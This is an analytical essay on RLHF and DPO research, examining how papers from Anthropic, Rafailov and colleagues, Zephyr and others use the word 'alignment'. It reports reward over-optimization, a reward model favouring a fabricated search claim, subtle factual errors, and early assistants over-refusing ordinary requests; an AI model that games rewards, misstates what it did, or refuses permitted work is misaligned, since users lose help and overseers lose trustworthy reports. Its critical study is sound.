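Early on, about 20 workers produced roughly 80% of the data. Bai and colleagues chose which workers to keep by reading their conversations for sophistication and variety, on the theory that people who write well also judge well. Unlike OpenAI, they did not screen for agreement with their own researchers. When they later checked about 320 comparisons, the researchers and the workers agreed only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor, though they suspect the sample was unrepresentative.

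OpenAI's screening built its researchers' views into the data. Anthropic's approach avoided this, but "harmless" then meant whatever a few dozen people took it to mean, and those people often disagreed with the researchers who reported the results.

### Reward scores and Elo scores

Bai and colleagues trained reward models on these choices (they call them preference models) in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. They report the workers' verdicts on finished models as Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If a model's score is D points above its rival's, its expected win rate is

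1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons, and a lead of 200 points to 76%. A one-point lead in reward is worth about 174 Elo points, or a 73% win rate. An Elo score, like a win rate, only measures a model relative to the models it is compared with.

The workers clearly preferred the RLHF models to the model that imitated the 2021 conversations, and the RLHF models trained on the weekly updates did best. Bai and colleagues also hired professional writers to compose ideal assistant replies. The workers preferred the helpful-and-harmless model's replies to the writers' in 56% of comparisons (57% in the paper's introduction), a lead of about 42 Elo points. They preferred the replies of a model trained only for helpfulness to the writers' in 51%.

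Bai and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, because many of the writers' prompts were "softball questions". They expect their models to fall well short of a skilled human assistant in real use.

The reward models also became less reliable as training went on. Bai and colleagues split the comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, then trained a language model against one reward model and scored it with the other. The two reward models agreed up to about 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used for training gave higher scores than the other. The workers' Elo scores didn't match the reward model's predictions either. This is a milder form of what happened in the Atari experiment.

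### When helpful and harmless conflict

A reward model trained only on the helpfulness data did far worse than chance on the red-teaming data, and vice versa. This is probably because the helpfulness data rewards engaging with the request, while the red-teaming data rewards declining it.

Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data did well on both, especially the larger ones. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times as much weight in training, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% in the smallest reward model but by only 1.5% in the largest. They suggest that larger models are better at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones.

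The conflict was easier to see in the assistants. Some early versions gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues trace this to their data collection. Red-teamers picked the worse reply, so the data showed what to avoid but never what an excellent reply to a harmful request looks like, and a plain refusal was enough to score well. Bai and colleagues wanted the model to act as a "hostage negotiator", explaining why a request is harmful and perhaps talking the person out of it. They partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts.

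The early assistants were harmless by the data's definition but were little help to a user who wanted to talk about a bad day. This is a failure of reward specification. It is also a reason not to treat a harmlessness score alone as a measure of alignment, because a model can raise the score by refusing more often.

In Anthropic's next paper, *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback* (2022), human feedback still trained the model to be helpful, but a language model now compared pairs of replies for harmlessness. Anthropic's researchers described the resulting reward models as competitive with ones trained on human labels. They also aimed to get rid of evasive answers. *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback?* (Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues, 2024) quotes one of the instructions, which was to judge which reply is less harmful and what "a wise,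 ethical, polite, and friendly person" would more likely say. Anyone can read and criticise a written instruction, unlike a crowdworker's private sense of "harmless". But if a model scores well because another model judged it harmless, people still have to check that the judgment was right.

### What "alignment training" improved

In the abstract, Bai and colleagues report that "this alignment training improves performance on almost all NLP evaluations". These natural language processing (NLP) tests cover general knowledge, common sense, trivia and story completion. They measure ability rather than alignment, so the sentence means that RLHF did not make the models less capable.

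The improvement appeared only in the two largest of the seven model sizes, with 13 and 52 billion parameters, and only when the prompt contained no worked examples. TriviaQA, a trivia test, was an exception. With worked examples, the two models did about as well as before. Smaller models got worse, some severely, an effect Ouyang and colleagues call an alignment tax. These conditions appear in the introduction but not in the abstract.

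The results for programming are similar. RLHF on ordinary conversation raised the largest code model's score on a set of Python problems, but Bai and colleagues call the gains modest. Giving the original code model a suitable prompt worked slightly better.

These results ease the worry about an alignment tax, at least for large models. But Bai and colleagues put them under the heading "Alignment with Human Values Has Many Benefits and Essentially No Cost to Performance", which equates the training procedure with its goal. They showed that training on crowdworkers' choices did little harm to large models' performance on these tests. Whether aligning a model with human values would harm performance is a separate question, and they had set aside whose values those would be.

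### Honesty

The 2022 paper's title omits "honest". In the first footnote, Bai and colleagues say they did not focus on honesty because they expected other methods to be more efficient than human feedback alone, though they call honesty crucial for AI alignment.

Honesty still had some role. The workers' instructions said that "lying isn't helpful" and asked them to reward honest replies. RLHF also raised the larger models' scores on a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. But the workers were not expected to do much fact-checking, and they often preferred replies with web addresses that did not work, which Bai and colleagues describe as probably one of the simplest lies to catch.

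They also tested their reward models on the comparisons from 2021. The best model chose the better answer 86% of the time, while another team had reported an average of 75% for people. They treat these comparisons as an independent standard, although Anthropic's own researchers had written them.

The reward model chose the wrong reply with high confidence on three items, all of which involved honesty. In the worst case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a web search. In the worse one, it claims to have done a search and gives a fluent explanation that puts the total number of electors at 270 (there are 538, and a candidate needs 270 to win). The reward model scored the worse reply much higher.

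This is a smaller version of the earlier contract example. There are only three items, and people wrote the misleading replies, while the reward model had learned from text written by language models. But the RLHF model also made subtle errors. When asked about the origin of the word "gaol", it gave a plausible history with mistakes that most readers would miss without a reference book. Bai and colleagues conclude that once errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalises them properly, and "the model's incentives may no longer be aligned".

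### Average behaviour, worst cases and stronger models

In their discussion, Bai and colleagues repeat the HHH definition of an aligned assistant, but a footnote makes it much more demanding: the assistant must be HHH "truly, thoroughly, and fundamentally", not "merely behaviorally" in some limited contexts. None of their tests could establish this, and they don't claim otherwise.

"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) says that it essentially studied average behaviour and left the worst case for later. If a model gives dangerous instructions once in 10,000 conversations, removing that answer would change its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, even though it may be the only answer that matters for safety.

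"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" (2022) warns that its methods may make models aligned only "on the surface", with harmful tendencies that could reappear in subtler situations. After RLHF, the models wrote more positively about every racial and religious group in the test, but this does not show that they treated the groups more equally. The models' gender biases still closely tracked those of the original language models.

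Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. This is expected when training changes the model only slightly, because a small change of size s raises the reward in proportion to s and the divergence in proportion to s². They conjecture that in this range training may mostly select among things the model could already do.

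Bai and colleagues also propose two tests of deeper alignment in their discussion. A truly helpful model should do as well from a plain instruction as an unaligned model does from worked examples, because it should not need examples to infer what the user wants. On TruthfulQA, RLHF closed a little less than half of the gap between the two, and Bai and colleagues say they are very far from closing it in general. A fully aligned model should also try to write correct code when the prompt contains buggy code, whereas a model that merely continues text might add more bugs. RLHF gave no advantage on this second test.

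Neither test is conclusive, since buggy code might confuse even a model whose goal is to help. But they come closer than a win rate to testing a model's goals, and the results were poor.

Bai and colleagues limit their aim to techniques that "can align AI models at present capability levels". The last concern they raise is whether the same techniques will work on more capable systems, and they expect to need others. This fairly describes what they had achieved, and the title is also accurate. In the abstract, they say only that the models "act as" helpful and harmless assistants. But they also use the phrase "alignment training" there without mentioning these limits, so someone who reads only the abstract could easily think the training had achieved more.

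### Are the criteria too vague?

Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues accept that RLHF has improved language models, but consider it "woefully insufficient" for making AI safe or ethical. One of their main objections is to the decision to let crowdworkers interpret the criteria themselves. They argue that without clear guidelines, the results will be inconsistent and ethical standards will weaken.

Helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness are each open to objection. "Less harmful" is a comparison, so the preferred reply can still do harm. The instruction in *Constitutional AI* ties harmlessness to being wise, ethical, polite and friendly, and these qualities can conflict. A model may write "I'm not sure" because those words are likely in that context, regardless of how likely it is to be right, which is a problem for honesty. Helpfulness depends on who is being helped, and an overcautious model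 may refuse an innocent question about how to "kill" a Linux process.

The point about comparisons is correct about scores, but Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues go too far when they infer that the preferred reply will still be harmful. Often one of the two replies is harmless, and a model repeatedly trained towards the better reply may end up refusing, as Anthropic's early assistants did. Dahlgren Lindström and colleagues make a stronger point about honesty. Workers who choose between two replies cannot see how likely the model is to be right, so their choices cannot reliably teach it to report its confidence accurately.

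Askell and colleagues had anticipated part of this criticism. They argue that when the criteria conflict for one person, such as when an honest remark hurts someone's feelings, the conflict is only apparent, because all three criteria can reduce to what is best for that person. When helping one person harms another, the conflict is real, and a developer has to decide whom the assistant should serve. The first argument works in theory, but a crowdworker choosing between two replies may not know what is best for the person.

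A more general defence is that researchers need a working definition before they can measure anything. On this view, the definition can be vague or imperfect as long as they say so and keep their claims within it. Medical researchers do something similar when they define "recovery" by a questionnaire score.

Askell and colleagues mostly pass this test because they state the definition, list its gaps and say they have not met it. Bai and colleagues pass it in their title, which names only helpfulness and harmlessness, the two criteria they worked on, but fail it when they write about "alignment with human values", because their own definition includes honesty and excludes merely behavioural success. They could accurately have written "more helpful and less harmful, according to our crowdworkers".

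### Do raters' choices express preferences?

In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) raise a problem that a clear definition doesn't solve. Survey researchers have known for decades that people answer questions they have no opinion on, or form an opinion on the spot in response to the wording. If raters do the same, a reward model may learn from answers that don't reflect any existing preference.

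To test this, they looked for people who had rated the same or very similar material more than once. They used two datasets with ratings on a 100-point scale: PRISM, where people rate chatbot replies, and PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is. They called a pair of ratings inconsistent if one person's scores differed by 15 points or more. This was true of 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

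They also report that the median PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56% of their own pairs. This is compatible with the overall rate of 20% only if the people who rated many similar pairs were much more consistent than the rest, so the 56% figure must be based on few pairs per person.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent cases involved exactly the same prompt and reply. One person rated a chatbot's routine answer to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues classify 25 of the 44 (57%) as "non-attitudes", meaning that the rater had no preference, and 14 (32%) as preferences made up on the spot. These are shares of cases already selected for being inconsistent, not of all ratings. They also relied on the content to tell the two categories apart, treating a greeting as something nobody could have a real preference about, so the classification, unlike the inconsistency itself,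 is partly a judgement.

The PluriHarms test used seven pairs of similar prompts. In three of the pairs, the prompts had the same meaning in different words. For these, 71% of the ratings differed by 15 points or less, and 17% differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a similar request in different technical language.

The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts 13 points higher for harm on average, and removing the least consistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that raters' inconsistency is biased towards leniency, so it won't average out. Part of this may have a simpler explanation. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will look more consistent whether or not their views are firmer.

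It is unclear how far this applies to Anthropic's data. Ghafouri and colleagues studied numerical ratings, whereas the HH-RLHF workers chose between two replies, which can be easier. The researchers accept that many such choices reflect stable preferences, particularly when one reply is clearly better. They also leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

Some evidence from Bai and colleagues counts against the strongest version of the objection. They discarded comparisons where the worker expressed only the weakest preference. Their final reward model predicted workers' choices on unseen helpfulness comparisons 74% of the time for the first batch and 67% for the last. Random choices could not be predicted this well. But a reward model can also predict choices that depend on something superficial, such as fluent wording, so accuracy alone does not show that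 the workers were choosing what they would value on reflection.

Letting workers define the words also means that one worker might take "helpful" to mean informative and another might take it to mean comforting. Both could answer consistently, so repeating the questions would not reveal the difference, as Ghafouri and colleagues point out. They suggest repeating a small subset of items to measure how often workers contradict themselves. Without that check, nobody can tell how much of the 37% disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and its workers came from different values and how much came from choices that the same worker would have reversed if asked again.

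## Direct preference optimization (2023)

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed that developers can do without the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning that OpenAI and Anthropic had used. Its method, DPO, fits the language model directly to the recorded choices. Lambert credits DPO with starting "an entire academic movement of aligning language models". The derivation shows fairly precisely what "aligning" means in that movement.

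### From the RLHF objective to the DPO loss

DPO keeps the RLHF objective, average reward minus β times the KL divergence from a frozen reference model, π_ref (usually π_SFT). If the reward function r is known and the language model can represent any set of probabilities, the objective has an exact solution:

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

The best model multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward. With β = 0.1, if one response's reward is 0.1 higher than another's, its probability relative to the other's rises by a factor of about 2.7. Dividing by Z(x), the sum of π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible responses, makes the probabilities add up to 1.

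To see why this is the optimum, solve the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β · log( π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β · log Z(x)

Putting this into the objective for any candidate model π gives β · log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between π and π\*. The first term doesn't depend on π, and the divergence is smallest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximizes the objective.

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because the sum runs over every possible text. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards, and both responses answer the same prompt. The term β · log Z(x) is therefore the same for both and cancels:

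probability that the labeler prefers y_w to y_l = σ( β · log( π\*(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π\*(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

DPO replaces π\* with the model in training, π, and adjusts it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible:

loss = −log σ( β · log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β · log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) )

The DPO loss is the reward model's loss from the RLHF pipeline, with the reward replaced by β times a log-ratio. The log-ratio measures how much more likely the model has become to give a response since DPO training began. This substitution is the reason for the paper's subtitle, *Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model*.

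Suppose β = 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of the chosen response in a pair by 2 and lowered that of the rejected one by 3. The chosen response is now about 7.4 times as likely as before, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. The margin is 0.1 × (2 − (−3)) = 0.5, and σ(0.5) is about 0.62, so the model implies a 62% chance that a labeler would prefer the chosen response. The loss on this pair is 0.47, down from 0.69 before training, when the margin was 0.

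The next training step gives this pair a weight of σ(−0.5), or about 0.38, down from 0.5 at the start, so pairs that the model already orders well count for less. Rafailov and colleagues also tried a simpler method that raises chosen responses and lowers rejected ones without this weighting. On the summarization task, the resulting model wrote "when" over and over.

The loss depends only on the difference between the log-ratios. Changes of −1 and −6 would give the same margin of 0.5, although both responses would have become less likely. The loss also doesn't account for who made the choice, why they made it or whether the chosen text is true. If someone swapped the labels in every pair, DPO would fit the swapped labels just as readily. In this derivation, to "align with human preferences" means to fit a dataset of choices without moving too far from the reference model.

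### Three experiments

In the first experiment, an existing sentiment classifier supplied the preferences instead of people. The task for GPT-2-large, a small OpenAI model from 2019, was to continue the opening words of IMDb film reviews in a positive tone. Rafailov and colleagues sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings, and the classifier picked the more positive continuation in each pair. The same classifier then scored the finished models.

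This setup was useful because the true reward was known, so the researchers could measure how much of it each method gained for a given KL divergence. They mainly compared DPO with proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in RLHF. DPO achieved the highest reward at every level of divergence, even compared with a version of PPO that received the classifier's scores directly. This is strong evidence that DPO optimizes well, but the experiment did not measure people's preferences.

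The second experiment used real human choices between summaries of Reddit posts, from the TL;DR dataset. DPO and PPO both started from the same version of GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, and GPT-4 compared their summaries with human-written ones. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, each at temperature 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token. On news articles, which neither model had trained on, DPO won 36% of comparisons against human-written summaries and PPO won 26%.

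The third experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, and single-turn conversations from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset. GPT-4 compared each generated reply with the one the crowdworker had chosen. GPT-4 was instructed to judge only which was "more helpful", although part of the dataset concerns harm. DPO was the only computationally efficient method that improved on the chosen replies.

The comparison with RLHF is weaker for dialogue. Rafailov and colleagues tested a publicly available PPO model but couldn't find a prompt or temperature at which it beat the base Pythia model. They instead sampled 128 replies and kept the one a reward model scored highest, as a "rough proxy" for PPO. DPO did about as well as this proxy or better. The abstract's claim that DPO "matches or improves response quality" in dialogue is based on this comparison.

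GPT-4, the judge, got one of the paper's sample conversations wrong. A user asked for 7 plus 2, and the crowdworker had chosen the reply "11". DPO's model answered nine, then rambled about an invented "arithmetic-prefix method". GPT-4 preferred "11" and called it accurate. Rafailov and colleagues point out GPT-4's mistake, but the crowdworker had also picked the wrong answer. Training on a pair like this would push the model towards "11", which would lower the loss even though the answer is wrong.

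### Checking the judge

Rafailov and colleagues checked GPT-4's judgments against human judgments only for the Reddit summaries. They had 25 volunteers, all Stanford students, recent graduates or visitors, and mostly computer scientists, compare summaries from three models with summaries from PPO at temperature 0. GPT-4 judged the same comparisons with two prompts, a simple one and one that also asked for concision. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model's summary to PPO's.

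| Model | Volunteers | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, concise prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 58% | 47% | 54% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 43% | 27% | 32% |
| PPO at temperature 1 | 17% | 13% | 12% |

With the simple prompt, GPT-4 would have ranked DPO below PPO. Rafailov and colleagues found that with this prompt GPT-4 chose longer, more repetitive summaries than people did, so they used the concise prompt, which matched the volunteers' judgments more closely, for their main results. This was sensible, but it means that they chose the prompt using the same comparisons that they cite to show GPT-4 is a reliable judge.

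On individual DPO summaries, GPT-4 with the concise prompt agreed with a volunteer 67% of the time, while two volunteers agreed with each other 65% of the time, so by that standard GPT-4 was a reasonable substitute for a volunteer. The volunteers preferred DPO to PPO in 58% of 272 judgements. The margin of error is about 6 points if the judgements are independent, so DPO's lead is probably real but may be small. GPT-4's judgements were not checked against volunteers' for dialogue, the task closest to what people expect of an "aligned" assistant.

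### Title, abstract and limitations

The title mentions preferences but not alignment. In the abstract, Rafailov and colleagues write that DPO can fine-tune models "to align with human preferences as well as or better than existing methods". If aligning with preferences means fitting the choices people made and producing outputs that win comparisons, the summarization results support the claim for models of up to 6 billion parameters.

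The paper's introduction is more ambitious, and describes selecting desired behaviour as crucial to building AI systems that are "safe, performant, and controllable". Its example is a misconception that half the population believes, which a model should know about but shouldn't assert in half of its answers on the subject. The loss can prevent this only if the raters recognize the misconception and reject it. None of the three experiments tested whether the models' statements were true. The discussion opens by calling preference learning a framework for training "capable, aligned language models", without specifying what they are aligned with.

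In discussing DPO's limitations, Rafailov and colleagues ask how it generalizes to unfamiliar inputs, whether it works on much larger models, and whether a slight decline late in the dialogue training was over-optimization. They also admit that GPT-4's evaluations depend on its prompt. They don't discuss whose preferences the data records, or whether those preferences favor true or harmless answers. These omissions matter much more if "aligned" means safe than if it means fitted to a dataset.

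### Do the models rank the chosen response higher?

The narrow claim can also be tested directly by checking whether a trained model gives the chosen response a higher probability than the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines "ranking accuracy" as the share of pairs for which the model does this. Most of the preference-tuned models in the study scored below 60% on common preference datasets, including HH-RLHF.

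On the validation data of AlpacaFarm, one such dataset, four well-known models with about 7 billion parameters scored 40–42%. Two of them had trained with DPO, and the others were Meta's Llama 2 Chat and Google's Gemma. Length explains part of this, since a long text is less likely than a short one of similar quality, and people often choose the longer response. But even after Chen and colleagues adjusted for length, the scores were only 53–54%, barely better than guessing. (The figures for UltraFeedback, another dataset, are harder to interpret, because there a model had to put four responses in exactly the right order, which guessing would achieve about 4% of the time.)

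The earlier worked pair shows how this can happen. Suppose the reference model gave the chosen response a log-probability of −60 and the rejected one −50, and training changed these by +2 and −3, to −58 and −53. The loss has fallen and the implicit reward favors the chosen response, but the model is still about 150 times more likely to write the rejected one. Chen and colleagues prove that if the reference model gives the rejected response a log-probability higher by c, the trained model ranks the pair correctly only once the loss falls to −log σ(βc). Here c is 10, so the loss would have to fall from 0.47 to 0.31. If c were 50, it would have to fall to 0.007.

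Ideal training would close many of these gaps. If 75% of raters prefer one response, the exact optimum of the DPO or RLHF objective multiplies its odds against the other by (0.75/0.25)^(1/β). With β = 0.1 this is about 59,000, more than enough to reverse the order in the example. Chen and colleagues estimate that perfect training on true preference rates would typically have given the four models ranking accuracies between 73% and 99%. They call the shortfall of 19 to 59 points an "alignment gap", using "alignment" to mean agreement with a preference dataset.

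In practice, training stops long before the optimum. Chen and colleagues trained three models with DPO on HH-RLHF and examined a sample of the training pairs. In the run they describe in detail, with Pythia-2.8B, the loss fell steadily, but when the model did best on unseen data, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs the model had initially ranked wrongly. DPO mostly widened the margin on pairs that were already in the right order.

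Win rates can still rise, because many small shifts towards chosen responses can make a model's new text more like what judges prefer. The order of the two recorded responses has little direct effect on what the model writes, since it will almost never reproduce either one word for word. Chen and colleagues found that ranking accuracy and win rate rose together early in training, while the model was close to the reference. As the model moved further away, ranking accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell. They suspect that pushing the margin too hard damages the writing ability the model gained in pretraining.

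The finding is consistent with the DPO paper, which says that training raises the *relative* probability of preferred responses. But it rules out a natural reading of "aligned with human preferences", that the model now favors whatever people chose. The evidence supports only that the model favors those responses more than it did before training. Chen and colleagues don't recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality, and they ran their training experiments on a single dataset. Still, anyone who defends "aligned" as a modest claim about fitting the data has to account for how loosely the model fits it.

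### "Alignment" as the name of a family

Other researchers soon changed the loss. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, grouped DPO with two relatives, IPO and SLiC-HF, under the name in their title. All three methods compute the same margin m from the log-ratios and differ only in how they penalize it:

| Method | Loss | At m = 0.5 | At m = 2 |
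|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −log σ(m) | 0.47 | 0.13 |
| IPO | (m − 1)² | 0.25 | 1 |
| SLiC-HF | max(0, 1 − m) | 0.5 | 0 |

DPO always gains from a larger margin, SLiC-HF stops pushing at 1, and IPO pushes the margin back down when it exceeds 1.

This family of methods has several names. *BPO* (2024) uses "direct alignment from preferences", and *Understanding the Logic of Direct Preference Alignment through Logic* (Richardson, Srikumar and Sabharwal, 2024) uses "direct preference alignment". Lambert's textbook has a chapter on "direct-alignment algorithms", and he writes that they make models "more aligned, smarter, and easier to use". *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) describes the aim of these methods as aligning a model directly from preference data by supervised learning.

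All these names use the sense in which any post-trained model counts as aligned, whatever the preferences are about and wherever they come from. *SAIL* (2026) applies the word to image generators, where the preferences concern qualities such as composition and realism. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) uses DPO to train a model to reframe how people explain events. A language model, rather than a person, scores several candidate texts, and the best and worst become the "preferred" and "rejected" responses.

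### Over-optimization

The DPO paper asked whether a drop in DPO's performance late in training was over-optimization, the failure seen in the Atari experiment, where the reward model's score rose while real performance collapsed. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) had measured this effect by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters. DPO might have avoided the problem because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

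Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of three sizes on the Reddit summaries, using all three losses and seven values of the penalty β. As the models moved further from the reference model, their win rates, judged by GPT-4, first rose and then fell. Runs with a weak penalty often did best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. IPO and the larger models were less prone to this.

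A formula that Gao and colleagues had found for RLHF also fitted these win rates:

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, and a and b are constants fitted to the data. If b is positive, R peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and then declines. The fit is good evidence that R rises and then falls, but weaker evidence for this formula, since a quadratic in d fit about as well.

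The same experiments compared win rates with accuracy, meaning how often the implicit reward ranked the chosen response above the rejected one. The two had no discernible relationship among models of the same size. A developer who uses this accuracy to decide when a model is "aligned" could therefore keep training well after the judge has started to prefer earlier versions.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*, trace the problem to the fixed dataset. DPO's built-in penalty approximates the KL penalty only while the model stays close to the one that wrote the responses. Once it moves away, training can lower the probability of both recorded responses, as in the example with changes of −1 and −6. Probabilities must add up to 1, so other texts become more likely, including ones that nobody has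 judged. Nguyen and colleagues propose giving more weight to pairs whose responses the current model is likely to write, with a limit on extreme weights. They report that this reduces over-optimization, especially when the penalty is weak.

*Proximal Preference Optimization* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same drift by limiting how far each update can move the model. It reports that its methods match or exceed DPO and a related method, KTO, in "alignment quality", which it measures by preference accuracy and growth in KL divergence on two versions of GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. These measurements are reasonable tests of an optimizer's stability, but given the earlier result about reward accuracy, they are a poor guide even to whether people would like the outputs.

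### Is "alignment" just a technical term here?

A researcher in this field could reply that none of this is misleading, because technical terms often have narrower meanings than everyday words. A statistician who calls a result "significant" isn't saying that it is important. Similarly, specialists understand "alignment" in a paper about DPO to mean preference fitting.

*Beyond RLHF* (2025) makes this reading explicit. It defines alignment as the task of improving the quality of a model's responses by means of human preferences, then gives the task a precise form. It assumes that an ideal "target" model π\* exists and that people choose response a over response b with probability

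π\*(a|x)^γ / ( π\*(a|x)^γ + π\*(b|x)^γ )

where γ is a positive constant. Alignment then means recovering π\* from the choices. Under some further assumptions, the paper proves that the error of its proposed methods shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons. It also offers an explanation for why RLHF, which learns from the model's own new responses, usually outperforms DPO.

This definition is clear and its claims can be checked, but it only assumes that the target model is ideal. The target is whatever model would account for the raters' choices, so if raters tend to choose confident bluffs, the target will produce them too. The definition also requires the target to give the more popular response the higher probability, which Chen and colleagues found real models mostly fail to do.

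The technical sense also leaves open whose preferences count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that when there are at least two types of users, no method can reliably learn from anonymous comparisons which response gives them the highest average reward. Suppose 60% of raters prefer response A by 2 points of reward, and 40% prefer B by 6 points. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A wins about 53% of comparisons, although B has the higher average reward. DPO can't distinguish this population from one in which every rater very slightly prefers A, because A would also win 53% of comparisons there, even though A would then have the higher average reward.

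The defence works only if papers keep to the narrow sense, and their opening pages often don't:

| Paper | Aim or benefit in the opening pages | What the paper fits or studies |
|---|---|---|
| Rafailov and colleagues (2023) | "Safe, performant, and controllable" systems | Recorded choices, with a classifier and GPT-4 as judges |
| Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) | "Human intent" | GPT-4's preferences between summaries |
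| Richardson and colleagues (2024) | "Human preferences", then "human AI alignment" | The logical structure of preference losses |
| *Beyond RLHF* (2025) | "Quality of responses" | Recovery of an assumed target model, and win rates |
| Nguyen and colleagues (2025) | "Human values" | Recorded choices, with a correction for drift |
| Liu and colleagues (2026) | "Human preferences" | Preference accuracy and KL growth |

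*Beyond RLHF* uses its definition consistently. Liu and colleagues follow theirs in the abstract but later describe RLHF as aligning outputs with "human values and preferences". Nguyen and colleagues write "human values" in the abstract and "human preferences" at the start of the introduction, as if the two were interchangeable.

The widest gap is in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026). It opens by saying that aligning models with human preferences "has become essential for safe and beneficial AI deployment", then classifies methods by how they model choices, how they limit drift and where their data comes from. It even notes that real preferences can be circular, with people choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, which no single reward function can represent.

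"Alignment" is more than a technical term in these papers. In most of the technical passages, "preference fitting" could replace it without changing the claim. In the survey's first sentence, though, the replacement would turn a statement that sounds obvious into one that needs an argument. Fitting a dataset of choices makes a model safe only to the extent that the people choosing could recognize the safer response and preferred it.

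## Open chat models scored on automatic benchmarks (2023–2026)

In the OpenAI and Anthropic studies, people chose between the models' answers. By late 2023, developers of small open models often used one language model to make those choices and the same or a different one to judge the trained model. Their abstracts still called the models aligned, even when no person had compared two answers during training or evaluation.

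Zephyr-7B, a chat model from Hugging Face, is the best-known case. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) begin the abstract of *Zephyr* with their aim of producing a smaller model "that is aligned to user intent". They call models that have only imitated a larger model's answers "unaligned" because these models "do not respond well to natural prompts". They write that their own model has "significantly improved intent alignment".

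Christiano used "intent alignment" to describe a system that is trying to do what its operator wants. Zephyr's introduction uses the term to describe a model that behaves as human users prefer. The team acknowledges that this has been hard to quantify, but says that two recent benchmarks, MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, "specifically target this behavior", and treats scores on them as measures of intent alignment.

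### How Zephyr learned its preferences

Zephyr started from Mistral-7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. The team first trained it to imitate about 200,000 conversations generated by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. They had filtered these from a set of 1.47 million because a model trained on the full set tended to begin answers with phrases such as "I don't have personal experiences", even when asked how to clean a car.

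The preferences came from UltraFeedback, a dataset of 64,000 prompts, each with four answers written by language models. GPT-4 rated every answer on criteria such as instruction-following, honesty and helpfulness. The team took the answer with the highest average rating as the preferred one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. It then trained the model on these pairs with DPO, which took a few hours.

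This training pushes the model towards answers that GPT-4 rates highly. The Zephyr experiments didn't examine how well those ratings match what users want.

### How answers become scores

MT-Bench has 80 questions in eight categories: writing, roleplay, reasoning, math, coding, extraction, STEM and humanities. None of the categories covers harmful requests. Each question has a fixed follow-up, so a model gives 160 replies. GPT-4 rates each reply from 1 to 10, and the average is the model's score.

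AlpacaEval has 805 questions without follow-ups. GPT-4 compares each of a model's answers with one from text-davinci-003, an OpenAI model from 2022, and the score is the share of comparisons the tested model wins. AlpacaEval 2 keeps the questions but uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the comparison model and the judge.

Changing the comparison model greatly affects the win rate. Zephyr won 90.6% of its comparisons on the first version. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) used Zephyr's recipe to train a DPO model from the same base model, and it won 12.5% on the second version.

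GPT-4 also tends to prefer longer answers, so a model can raise its win rate by writing more. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. They fit a regression to the judge's choices, which in simplified form is

probability that the judge prefers the model = σ( a + b · tanh(d) + c )

Here a is the model's general advantage over its rival, and d is the difference in length between the two answers, divided by the typical size of that difference. Tanh limits the effect of extreme differences, b measures how much the judge favors longer answers, and c adjusts for how hard each question is. The length-controlled win rate is the regression's prediction when d is 0, averaged over the questions.

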